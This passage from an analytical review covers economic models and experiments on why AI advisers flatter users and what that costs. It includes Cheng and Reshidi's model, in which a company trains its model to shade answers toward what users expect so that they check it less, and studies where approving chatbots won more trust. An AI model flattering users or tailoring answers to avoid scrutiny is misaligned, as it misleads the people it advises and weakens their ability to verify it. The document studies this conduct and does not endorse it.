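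If demand is strong, the flattered firm ends the period with 114 and the accurate one with 86. If demand is weak, the accurate firm has 133 and the flattered one 67. The flattered firm comes out ahead in six periods out of ten, but it loses more in the bad periods than it gains in the good ones. The average change per period in the logarithm of its wealth, relative to the accurate firm's, is:

0.6 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.105

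This is the negative of the relative entropy, and it amounts to a fall of about 10% per period in the firm's wealth relative to its accurate rival's. After 20 periods, with the expected 12 strong and eight weak, a firm that started with the same wealth as its accurate rival has 12% as much.

The same calculation for milder and stronger flattery gives these results:

| Believed chance of strong demand (truth: 60%) | Average loss in log wealth per period | Wealth relative to an accurate firm after 20 typical periods | Chance of being ahead after 20 periods | Periods until the average loss outgrows the typical swing from luck |
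|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.005 | 90% | 42% | about 380 |
| 80% | 0.105 | 12% | 13% | about 21 |
| 95% | 0.556 | less than 0.01% | 2% | about 5 |

An error of 20 percentage points is four times as large as an error of five, but it costs a firm about 19 times as much, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of a small error. A firm misled by mild flattery therefore falls behind its competitors very slowly. At the other extreme, a firm that feels certain of strong demand bets everything on it and is ruined the first time demand is weak.

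A mildly flattered firm can stay ahead of an unbiased one that lacks information. Suppose the unbiased firm starts by treating every possible frequency of strong demand as equally likely and learns only from results. After 20 typical periods, it has about 27% as much wealth as a firm that knew the true frequency all along. The flattered firm, which always believes the frequency is 65%, has 90%. The unbiased firm eventually wins because its error shrinks, but it needs about 550 periods to catch up. A candid adviser that knows little may therefore be worth less for a long time than a well-informed one that flatters slightly.

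The market also rewards only the most accurate beliefs that anyone holds. In Blume and Easley's example, the price of a claim on an outcome is the average of everyone's beliefs about its probability, weighted by wealth. If everyone believes the probability is 80% when it isn't, the price stays wrong.

Selection can make a correct price less accurate. If half the wealth belongs to firms that believe 50% and half to firms that believe 70%, the price starts at the true probability of 60%. Measured by relative entropy, 50% is slightly closer to the truth than 70%, so wealth gradually shifts to the firms that believe 50% and the price drifts towards their belief. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when the market selects the most accurate participant, opposite errors no longer cancel out.

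### How saving can make up for bad beliefs

The survival index depends on patience as well as accuracy, so a firm misled by mild flattery can compensate by saving more. In the example, β is the share of its wealth that a firm reinvests each period. If the accurate firm reinvests 95%, the firm that believes 65% can match its growth by reinvesting about 95.5%. If it reinvested slightly more than that, it would eventually own the whole market. The firm that believes 80% has been flattered more strongly and would have to reinvest 105% of its wealth, which is impossible without outside money.

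Flattery may encourage owners to save more, since those who expect excellent returns have more reason to leave their money in the business. Blume and Easley use this mechanism to show how incomplete markets can fail to favour accurate beliefs. In their example, two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money. One knows this, while the other believes that it triples money and so saves more. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to 2.5% in nine periods. If markets were complete, the accurate investor could bet against the tripling and win.

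Blume and Easley admit they contrived the numbers in their example, and incomplete markets don't always reward optimism. Sandroni points out that accurate investors who maximize the average logarithm of their wealth do well even in incomplete markets. But the example shows that competition can reward a mistaken belief because of how it leads people to act.

### Bold investors who get lucky

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information as if it were useful. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modelled noise traders who misjudge risk. These traders take excessive risks and consume more than rational investors do, yet they can earn higher returns on average and are almost certain to end up with a large share of total wealth.

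The two firms from the earlier example show how this might happen. Suppose each firm now operates in its own town and money placed on the right outcome doubles, whatever other firms believe. The flattered firm, which puts 80% of its money on strong demand, earns 12% per period on average, while the accurate firm earns only 4%. Yet after 20 periods the median accurate firm has 50% more money than it started with, and the median flattered firm has 18% of its money left. The lucky 1.6% of flattered firms that see strong demand in at least 17 of the 20 periods raise the group's average, because they hold about two-thirds of its wealth.

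If the industry began with thousands of firms of each kind, the flattered firms would together have about four times as much wealth as the accurate firms after 20 periods, even though most flattered firms would have done badly. Nearly all the largest firms would be flattered ones.

Blume and Easley object that flattered firms can't keep winning by luck forever. Each one eventually falls behind, so any finite group of them does too, and only an infinite supply of firms could keep producing enough lucky ones. They are right about the long run, but in an industry with thousands of firms, some flattered ones can keep winning by luck for 20 periods or more.

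They also object that the noise traders in De Long and colleagues' model don't affect prices. If optimists held most of the wealth, they would bid up the price of whatever they favoured, and accurate investors could profit by taking the other side. In the example with the shared 200, the flattered firm does worse even on average, with 95 after one period against the other firm's 105. Companies that bid for the same sites are closer to that example, while companies that expand in separate towns are closer to the one with fixed odds.

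For only a few firms to get lucky, firms must also face separate risks. If a widely used AI adviser led all its clients to make the same bet, they would win or lose together.

### Confidence that improves performance

In the contests that Johnson and Fowler modelled, overconfidence helps because it leads contestants to claim more prizes. Compte and Postlewaite's *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004) explores the possibility that believing in success also makes it more likely. Their example is a lawyer who argues better when confident. She dismisses some defeats as flukes and so overestimates how often she wins. This leads her to accept some cases she should refuse, but she performs better in all those she takes.

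They prove that if confidence helps at all, a little of this bias is always beneficial in the long run. A slightly optimistic lawyer accepts only a few extra cases and loses little on them because they are close to worthwhile, while the extra confidence helps her in every case she takes.

Suppose that winning a case is worth 1 and that the cost of taking one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A lawyer with accurate beliefs has a 60% chance of winning, and each ten points of added confidence raise that chance by one point. With accurate beliefs, she gains an average of 0.180 per case offered. If mild flattery leads her to believe her chance is 65%, she wins 60.5% of the time and gains slightly more, 0.182. If stronger flattery raises her belief to 80%, she wins 62% of the time but gains only 0.176, because she takes too many cases that aren't worth their cost.

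Compte and Postlewaite draw their evidence largely from short laboratory tasks. In one experiment, people whom researchers had put in a low mood were worse at spotting contradictions in a text. This supports the idea that feelings affect performance, but it doesn't show how much a flattering adviser would raise a company's profits over several years.

Compte and Postlewaite also recognize that overestimating the odds, in itself, only leads to worse choices. A candid and warm adviser might therefore provide most of the benefit by giving the lawyer accurate odds when she chooses her cases and encouraging her before the hearing. It is unclear whether encouragement works as well on someone who knows the odds.

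### Why ordinary firms escape the theorems

An insurer that prices thousands of separate risks a year fits the theorems' assumptions fairly well if it quickly learns which policies lead to claims. The chain of physiotherapy clinics doesn't fit them well because it makes one large decision a year. Each period in the table would last a year, so the loss from believing 65% instead of 60% would take nearly 400 years to become distinguishable from luck.

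The chain either opens the clinics or doesn't, so it also can't spread its money across outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. As a result, small errors in its estimates often have no effect. The plan for four new clinics needed a 60% chance of success to break even and had only 30%, so an adviser who raised the estimate to 35% would have done no harm. Flattery causes a loss only if it pushes the estimate past the break-even point. The loss is small if the true chance is just below that point and grows as the true chance gets lower.

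Slow feedback weakens selection further. In the models, bets are settled every period, and the losers have less to invest in the next. A real company can borrow against a failing project for years before anyone has to admit the loss. Meanwhile, rivals with more accurate beliefs have few ways to profit from its mistake. Investors can bet against a publicly traded company, at some cost and risk, but rarely against a private one.

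Friedman wrote that outside resources could keep an unprofitable firm in business. In the example with the shared 200, a parent company could keep the firm that believes 80% level with its accurate rival by adding about 11% to its funds each period. Governments sometimes support banks and large employers in this way, and wealthy owners support newspapers and football clubs.

Lenders and investors could discipline firms that make bad decisions by refusing to fund them. But Blume and Easley note that investors with mistaken beliefs may fund such firms, whose survival then depends on how long the investors' money lasts. If the investors also rely on a flattering adviser, the funding may continue for many years.

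## Models of why advisers flatter and organizations let them

The market models show what a firm loses by acting on flattering advice, but they take the firm's beliefs as given. Other economists have modeled why advisers tell people what they want to hear, and why organizations tolerate this when they would profit from better advice. In several of these models, everyone wants the truth, but advisers flatter because of how people judge and pay for advice.

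### Reporting the boss's opinion back to the boss

In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a boss needs to know some quantity, such as how many months a new clinic will take to fill its appointment book. She has a rough estimate. An employee can produce a better one if he works at it, but she can't see how hard he works. If nobody will learn the true figure in time, she can only compare his estimate with her own and pay him more when the two are close.

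This works as long as the employee doesn't know what she thinks. Her estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so his best guess at her estimate is also his best guess at the truth. But suppose his research points to 18 months, with a typical error of two months, while her estimate has a typical error of six. He then hears a remark suggesting that she expects six months, and his reading of her opinion also has a typical error of six months. His best guess at the truth is now 17.4 months, but his best guess at her estimate is 11.7, and he earns more by reporting 11.7. She can't simply correct for his flattery, because she doesn't know how much of her opinion he has picked up.

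A flat wage would remove employees' temptation to tell managers what they want to hear, but it would also remove much of their reason to do the research. Prendergast finds that firms may still do best to give up incentive pay so that employees stay honest. The pressure to conform also tends to centralize decisions.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that a boss in this position should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. It suggests they do so because their own bosses think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. This is plausible, but the post offers no data.

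People who consult an AI model often state their opinion along with the question, so a developer that trains on their immediate ratings can reward the model for agreeing with them, much as a boss can reward an employee for repeating the boss's known views. An organization can easily reduce this problem by having staff ask the question before they reveal their own view.

Promotion can have the same effect as pay. In Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees compete for a promotion by making investment decisions. They agree with their supervisor too much when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards.

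In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001), the economist Walter Block argues that yes-men are a problem of government, because market firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas little or nothing of the kind happens to governments. But in Prendergast's model, the incentive pay that gets employees to work also makes them conform. A rival that abolished incentive pay would have honest employees, but they would find out less, so the rival might not win. Block's argument is stronger for a firm such as a securities trader, which sees within days how advice turned out and can pay for results instead of agreement.

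### Bad news that everyone has seen

Prendergast's employee knowingly withholds part of the truth, whereas the people in Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) deceive themselves. Members of a group working on a joint project all see the same good or bad news about it, and each can accept bad news or find a reason to disregard it. Disregarding it leads to bad decisions, but in the meantime it lets people enjoy looking forward to success instead of dreading failure.

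Whether denial spreads depends on what it does to other people. If continued effort still helps the group after bad news, as it might in a sports team that is losing, other people's optimism makes the situation less bleak and therefore easier to face. If continued effort does harm, other people's denial makes the truth worse, and each member has more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It can be strong enough for a group to settle into either realism or denial, with neither correcting itself, if:

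(1 − *q*)(*G* + *L*) < *d* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance of good news, *G* is what the project gains per person if everyone works on it after good news, and *L* is what it loses if everyone works on it after bad news. The share of each person's result that depends on the others is *d*, which Bénabou uses to measure cohesion, in the sense of a shared fate. When the condition holds, denial can sustain itself for some range of weights people might put on hope and dread.

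For an example project with *q* = 0.9, *G* = 1, *L* = 2 and *d* = 0.6, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 1.2, so the condition holds easily. In this example, working lowers each person's payoff by 0.2, and people care three-quarters as much about their expectations as about the result. After bad news, a group of realists stops work and everyone gets zero. One person who carried on alone would lose 0.2 from working and another 0.8 from the project but gain 0.75 from false hope, ending at −0.25, so the group stays realistic.

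But if everyone else carries on, a lone realist loses 1.2 through the others' actions and 0.9 to dread, a total of −2.1. Someone who joins in loses 2 and then another 0.2, but gains about 0.5 in hope, a total of about −1.7. Joining in hurts less, so denial lasts too. Denial leaves the group with about a quarter less value than realists could have expected before any news arrived. The hope doesn't make up for this, because people who know they tend to explain away bad news can't fully enjoy good news either.

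Everyone in this group has already seen the bad news, so a candid AI adviser that repeats it may change nothing. A flattering adviser could do damage by making denial easier. Bénabou allows for a penalty for ignoring evidence, such as the strain of rationalizing it. In the example, denial stops being self-sustaining if that penalty exceeds about 0.4 per person. An AI model that supplies a plausible reinterpretation on request could bring the penalty back below that level.

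Workers also adopt their manager's realism or denial more than the manager adopts theirs, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while workers' excess optimism does managers little harm. The adviser that the chief executive uses may therefore matter more than the one the company gives its staff.

Bénabou uses the same reasoning to explain why organizations protect dissent in advance. Once bad news has arrived, members of a group in denial may all want to silence anyone who mentions it, but beforehand they would agree to protect that person. Before it knows which projects will go wrong, a company could similarly require every investment proposal sent to the board to include a candid AI assessment.

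Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had formally tested for this kind of denial across a whole firm or market, and relies on case studies and inquiries. Some of the evidence points to sincere belief. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any time. Managers who packaged mortgages for sale before the 2008 crisis were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the market. This makes it unlikely that they knew what was coming, but it doesn't show that they got their optimism from one another.

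### What agreement is worth to an organization

Organizations tolerate too much agreement partly because it has advantages. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) models how shared beliefs and values affect a firm. When members share them, managers delegate more and monitor less, and people work harder, coordinate faster, and spend less effort trying to influence one another. They also experiment less and collect less information.

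People may choose like-minded colleagues because they want good decisions. In an earlier working paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen points out that someone who believes in a course of action expects those who share that belief to do the right thing. A manager who is 80% sure that the chain should expand will think an adviser who favours expansion has an 80% chance of being right, and one who opposes it a 20% chance. An outsider who thinks the odds are even would rate the two advisers equally. Van den Steen finds that, from an outsider's point of view, firms on average invest too much in like-mindedness. By the same logic, a manager who sincerely wants the more accurate of two AI advisers could pick the flatterer.

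Disagreement can improve decisions even when the dissenters know nothing that the decision maker doesn't. In Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), an informed decision maker picks a project, someone else carries it out, and each has a favourite. If their favourites differ, the decision maker has more reason to follow the evidence, and the choice is more credible to the implementer. However, people put less effort into projects they don't like.

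Suppose the clinic chain can either expand or improve its existing clinics. The evidence is equally likely to favour either option. The favoured option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. The manager values a successful expansion 1.8 times as much as a successful improvement. If her staff share her preference, she always expands and succeeds half the time. If they dislike expansion, their lower effort cuts its chance of success by a fifth. That is just enough to make her follow the evidence, which raises her success rate to 54%. But if the evidence were weaker, with success rates of 52% and 48%, she would expand regardless, and the staff's reluctance would lower her success rate from 50% to 40%.

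A candid AI adviser doesn't exert this kind of pressure, because overruling it doesn't make a plan's execution any worse. AI agents that carry out plans also work just as hard on poor ones. If a firm replaces sceptical staff with such agents, it may lose a check on its managers that a candid adviser wouldn't restore.

### Customers who want confirmation and customers who want the truth

Two well-known models of newspapers give opposite predictions about whether competition reduces slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, though they also dislike blatant slant. If every reader believes *b* and the data show *D*, a newspaper does best to report:

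report = (*wb* + *kD*) / (*w* + *k*)

Here *w* is the strength of readers' wish for confirmation, and *k* is the strength of their dislike of slant. The same model can be applied to a user who asks an AI how long the clinics will take to fill. If she expects six months, the data point to 18, and the two motives are equally strong, she would hear 12 months, which would please her more than either six or 18.

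In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, two rival newspapers with identical readers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and competition only drives down the price. If readers disagree, competition makes slant worse. A monopolist aims at the middle as long as readers aren't too far apart, but two rivals move to opposite sides because similar newspapers have to compete on price. In the main case, each rival slants toward a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as its most extreme reader.

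Newspapers in this model slant by leaving facts out. Two newspapers with opposite slants leave out different facts, so a reader who buys both gets the full picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does.

Chatbots may not offer that consolation. A newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, whereas a chatbot can fit its answer to each user. Someone who asks two flattering chatbots the same leading question may get two answers that omit the same inconvenient facts. That user is in the same position as a reader in a market where all readers agree, even if the public is diverse. Asking one of the chatbots to argue the opposite case might recover some of the missing facts.

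In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), customers want only the truth but don't know which sources are good. A report that contradicts what they already believe makes them suspect the source is poor. Consider a user who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. She assumes her adviser reports honestly and thinks it is equally likely to be infallible or right 90% of the time. An infallible adviser would confirm the claim 80% of the time, and a 90% accurate one would confirm it 74% of the time. Her confidence that the adviser is infallible therefore rises to 52% if it confirms the claim and falls to 43% if it rejects it.

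The weaker adviser therefore gains by agreeing with her even when its own evidence implies a 69% chance that she is wrong. If she always learned the truth later, it would gain by disagreeing instead. Her confidence that the adviser is infallible would average 36% after an honest rejection and 16% after a flattering confirmation, because an infallible adviser would never confirm a false claim. In this example, the adviser benefits from candour if she learns the truth more than about 30% of the time. Competition can help in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because an independent rival may reveal the truth.

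The two models differ in why customers prefer a source that agrees with them. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that people enjoy confirmation itself, so they would stay with a flattering source even if they later learned the facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that people treat agreement as a sign of quality, so they would leave the source once they had a better sign. Observing whether users leave an adviser after discovering that it misled them would help distinguish these motives. Both probably matter, in different proportions for a question about tax than for one about a divorce.

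### Agreeing to avoid a check

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company can benefit from flattery even if users want accuracy and agreement itself earns the company nothing. They consider a company that advertises how reliable its AI model is, for example on graduate-level mathematics. A user asks about another topic, where the model may be less reliable. The company knows how reliable it is on that topic, but she doesn't. Her question conveys what answer she expects. The company decides in training how the model should turn its best estimate into an answer. It wants her to keep believing that the model is as good as advertised, because she will leave once she is convinced that it isn't.

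If nobody checked the answers, the company would gain by making the model exaggerate. An honest adviser combines new evidence with what people already had reason to believe, and gives better evidence more weight. A reliable model's honest answers therefore tend to be further from the user's expectation than a weak model's, so a weak model looks better if it makes its answers bolder. Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a different result because a source in their setup can only say yes or no, and a poor source that reports honestly contradicts the customer's expectation more often than a good source does.

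In Cheng and Reshidi's main numerical example, an answer from a model as good as advertised would put 97% of the weight on evidence, but an honest answer from the actual model would put only 30% on it. If nobody checks, the company does best when each answer departs from the user's expectation 1.8 times as far as an honest one would. Random checking lowers that multiple to 1.19 if users check a quarter of answers and to 1.06 if they check every answer, but never to 1, which would be honest.

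Flattery appears when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check tends to hurt the weaker model even when it has answered honestly, because its estimates are further from the truth. The company therefore gains by moving answers toward what the user expects, which makes a check less likely. In the example, when the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer toward a quarter for a surprising one, the best policy is to flatter in about 85% of cases. In the rest, where the model's estimate is already far from what the user expects, the best policy is still to exaggerate.

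As advertised reliability approaches perfection, the calculation becomes simple. For each question, the company picks the answer that minimizes:

chance of a check × (*v* + *x*²)

Here *v* is the variance of the model's own error, and *x* is the distance between its answer and its honest best estimate. The product measures the expected damage to the company's reputation.

The manager in the earlier example expects new clinics to fill in six months. Suppose the model's best estimate is 18 months. She checks 10% of answers that match her expectation, and the chance of a check rises by 2.5 percentage points for each month an answer differs from it. The table compares four possible answers for two models, one whose estimates are typically off by six months and one whose estimates are typically off by nine.

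| Answer given | Chance of a check | Expected damage, typical error of six months | Expected damage, typical error of nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (candid) | 40% | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| 17 months | 37.5% | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| 12 months | 25% | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| 6 months (full agreement) | 10% | 18.0 | 22.5 |

The better-informed model does best to shade its answer by about a month. The less-informed model does best to give exactly the answer the manager expected, because a check would make it look very bad whatever it said. If she checked all answers equally often, both would do best to say 18, except for the slight exaggeration that remains when the advertised standard is less than perfect.

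Cheng and Reshidi show that checking only surprising advice can be rational. If a manager's superiors blame her for errors only when she departs from existing plans, she has good reason to check advice that would make her depart from them. This suggests that the habit will be common in organizations that punish unconventional mistakes.

The theory also assumes that users know how the company has trained the model to report, though few do, and it treats advice as a single number. But the company need not work out the best policy, since it could arrive at much the same one by keeping the versions of its model that retain the most users.

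Cheng and Reshidi designed the theory partly to explain why flattery varies by topic. They cite an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which models accepted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the models have enough information about elementary mathematics to reject a wrong answer. Topics on which a model has very little information would provide a sharper test. If advertised reliability is held fixed, the theory predicts that flattery also fades on those topics and exaggeration replaces it.

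One consequence is that competing on test scores can give developers more reason to flatter. If a company advertises higher reliability while its business advice stays the same, checks on that advice become more damaging, and the incentive to flatter grows. Removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove this incentive.

### Advising someone who also asks a chatbot

A client's access to a second adviser can distort even well-meant advice from the first. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict the assistant's advice but doesn't know whether the client will ask for it. The client averages any advice she gets with her own opinion. The adviser chooses a recommendation to bring her final decision as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth.

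Suppose the true figure is 18 months, but the client believes it is six and her chatbot would give the same answer. She gives the adviser twice as much weight as her own opinion and the chatbot equal weight. With no chatbot, the adviser would say 24 months, which she would average down to 18. If there is an even chance she asks the chatbot, the adviser's best recommendation rises to about 26. She then settles on 19.4 months if she doesn't ask it and 16.1 if she does.

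Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this counteraction in a forecasting game with 69 people, and it lowered the average error without eliminating it. The improvement depends on clients not noticing what the adviser is doing. If they noticed, they would discount the recommendation and have trouble believing an adviser who simply said 18.

### Where the models predict candour

Fast feedback favours candour in most of these models. In Nyman and Cummins's model, employees conform less when more information arrives after the decision, and in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, sources slant less when customers are likely to learn the truth. An outsider can measure feedback on a given kind of advice by recording how long errors take to show and in what share of cases anyone checks. Cheng and Reshidi add that people must check welcome answers about as often as unwelcome ones. A company can meet this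 condition by auditing a random sample of its AI advice. If it investigates only when a manager complains, it fails the condition and may be training its supplier to avoid complaints.

Buyers can also learn how good an adviser is before they use it. The incentives in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model and in Cheng and Reshidi's arise because users have to infer quality from the answers. Published accuracy figures for the user's own field, such as the share of an adviser's past sales forecasts that came true, would leave users less to infer. These figures would make little difference to someone who wants reassurance. But a company that buys an adviser for its managers doesn't enjoy the flattery they receive, and it can choose based on accuracy if it doesn't let the managers' satisfaction scores decide the purchase.

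Who pays the adviser matters most when the person advised wants confirmation or judges advice by how well it matches her own opinion. If a bank pays for the assessment of a borrower's expansion plan, the adviser gains nothing by pleasing the borrower, and the bank loses money if the plan fails. The adviser may still flatter the bank, for instance by finding fault with a borrower the loan officer already distrusts. Payment by a third party therefore works best when that party does not prefer a particular answer and sees the results. Researchers could test this prediction against the records of credit raters, auditors and inspectors.

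## Experiments in which people choose between flattering and candid AI

If people like candid advice less, competition for users will work against it even where it leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested this by having people talk to chatbots that flatter to different degrees, then asking which they trust and would use again. People discussing personal problems mostly favour the more flattering chatbot, while people making decisions for money slightly prefer an ordinary chatbot to one that flatters more. The experiments compared different pairs of chatbots, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

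### How much more often AI takes the user's side

In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. Another model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", according to the paper's summary.

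That figure is in percentage points. According to the tables in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The models' average on these questions was therefore 48 points higher than the human rate, and more than twice as high. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also gives the differences in the journal's chart as percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

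Both rates leave out the majority of answers, which neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly objected to it. Across all answers, humans openly endorsed the action 12% of the time and the models 25% on average. The gap was larger for open objections, which humans made 19% of the time and the models only 3%.

Reddit is a harsh standard of comparison because its users often enjoy an argument. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and offer a fairer test. Their participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant who had much the same instructions as the AI, and some had no advice. The AI still affirmed what the person had in mind, openly or by implication,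 in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

In the same experiment, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when the researchers put the decision to it directly. When it advised participants in conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

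Participants noticed that the AI agreed with them more than human advisers did. They also rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Agreement may explain only part of the higher ratings, because the AI also wrote eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons.

### Quarrels with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum. Forum readers had blamed the person who described the dispute, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Some participants read a reply that approved of their conduct, and the others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds.

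After one conversation about their own quarrel, people who had talked to the approving AI rated their conduct about one point more right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the disapproving one, and they were half a point less willing to make amends. Approving replies had larger effects when the conduct was made up. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approving ones.

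People also rated the approving AI's replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue from these results that developers have little reason to curb flattery.

The live conversations are a poor test of candour, however. The instructions printed in the earlier version of the paper told the disapproving AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. Yet the researchers had looked for disputes in which reasonable people could side with either party, so a candid AI would have sided with some of the users. The imagined disputes come closer to a fair test because the disapproving reply matched the verdict of many human readers. The approving reply still had an advantage there, with willingness to return again about 13% higher.

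That advantage depended heavily on tone. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants read replies in a neutral, machine-like style and others read replies that sounded like a close friend. Approval raised moral trust, the belief that the adviser is honest and well-meaning, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the style was machine-like, but made almost no difference when it was friendly. In figures from the earlier version by Cheng and colleagues, approval increased willingness to return by 0.83 points with the machine-like style and about 0.26 with the friendly one, although this gap between styles didn't survive a correction for testing many outcomes at once. A candid adviser may therefore be able to regain much of the favor it loses with users by being warm. Friendliness had no detectable effect on how far the replies shifted people's judgment of the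 dispute.

Participants also had trouble recognizing flattery. After the live conversations, 7% of those who had talked to the approving AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving AI. This is roughly what we would expect from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, in which customers take agreement as a sign that the source is good. People who thought the adviser was objective were also swayed more by its approval. Many satisfied customers would probably agree with a company that advertised its flattering adviser as impartial.

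### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

The experiments on quarrels had no neutral adviser, partly because people in early trials often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which used three versions of GPT-4o. The flattering version supported the user's views, the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

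In their longest experiment, 1,364 American adults either used one of these versions for three weeks or had no AI conversations. Those who used the AI talked to it 12 times, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plan was questionable, so that the AI's approval could do harm.

People with the flattering version felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51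 points against 5.70), though they spent just as much time with them.

These effects are small. About 16% of participants dropped out before the end, and the rate didn't differ significantly among the three versions. This is mildly encouraging for candour, since three weeks of having their reasoning challenged did not noticeably drive people away. But participants got a $10 bonus for finishing, a reason to stay that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

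A separate experiment let people choose between versions, as they would in a market. Each of 500 participants briefly discussed a personal problem with all three versions, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Participants chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that they chose the other two about 25% and 20% of the time.

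The reasons people gave suggest that those who picked the flattering version wanted comfort. They were more likely to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, the flattering version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and reassurance but not for information. Many users seem to resemble the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, who enjoy confirmation for its own sake.

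The 54.6% may overstate the demand for flattering content, as distinct from a sympathetic tone. The researchers made the neutral version by running the model a second time to remove validating language from its replies. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, but the second pass could also have removed sympathy that a warm, candid adviser would keep. Participants could not choose an adviser that was openly sympathetic and still said the plan was a mistake.

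If a company must give everyone the same adviser, these results favour the flattering one. If it can offer several, 45% of users is a large market for something else. Ibrahim and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that a choice of styles won't protect users because most will choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. Both readings fit the data, since theirs is about how most people will fare rather than which products can survive.

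### Thirty decisions and a more flattering chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied the kinds of choices economists usually examine. Their 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30 tasks. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

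The ordinary chatbot also flattered users. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected such advice to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Without AI, the average choices of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap, while the more flattering version closed almost none of it. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the effect of the advice, but it didn't make choices more extreme than they were without AI.

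Convergence isn't always an improvement, since some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no objectively right answer. The seven tasks that do have one offer better evidence. In those, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. Results may differ on other tasks. Batista and Griffiths found that when people try to discover a hidden rule, AI can strengthen their bias toward their first guess.

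Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice can still help because it contains information and users allow for the slant. Suppose the manager planning new physiotherapy clinics knows that her adviser takes about four months off its honest estimates to please her. If it says 14 months, she adds four and gets the honest estimate of 18. If an update makes it take off seven months, it says 11, and she still adds four and gets 15. The extra flattery misleads her only because she isn't used to it. Consistent with this, people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often.

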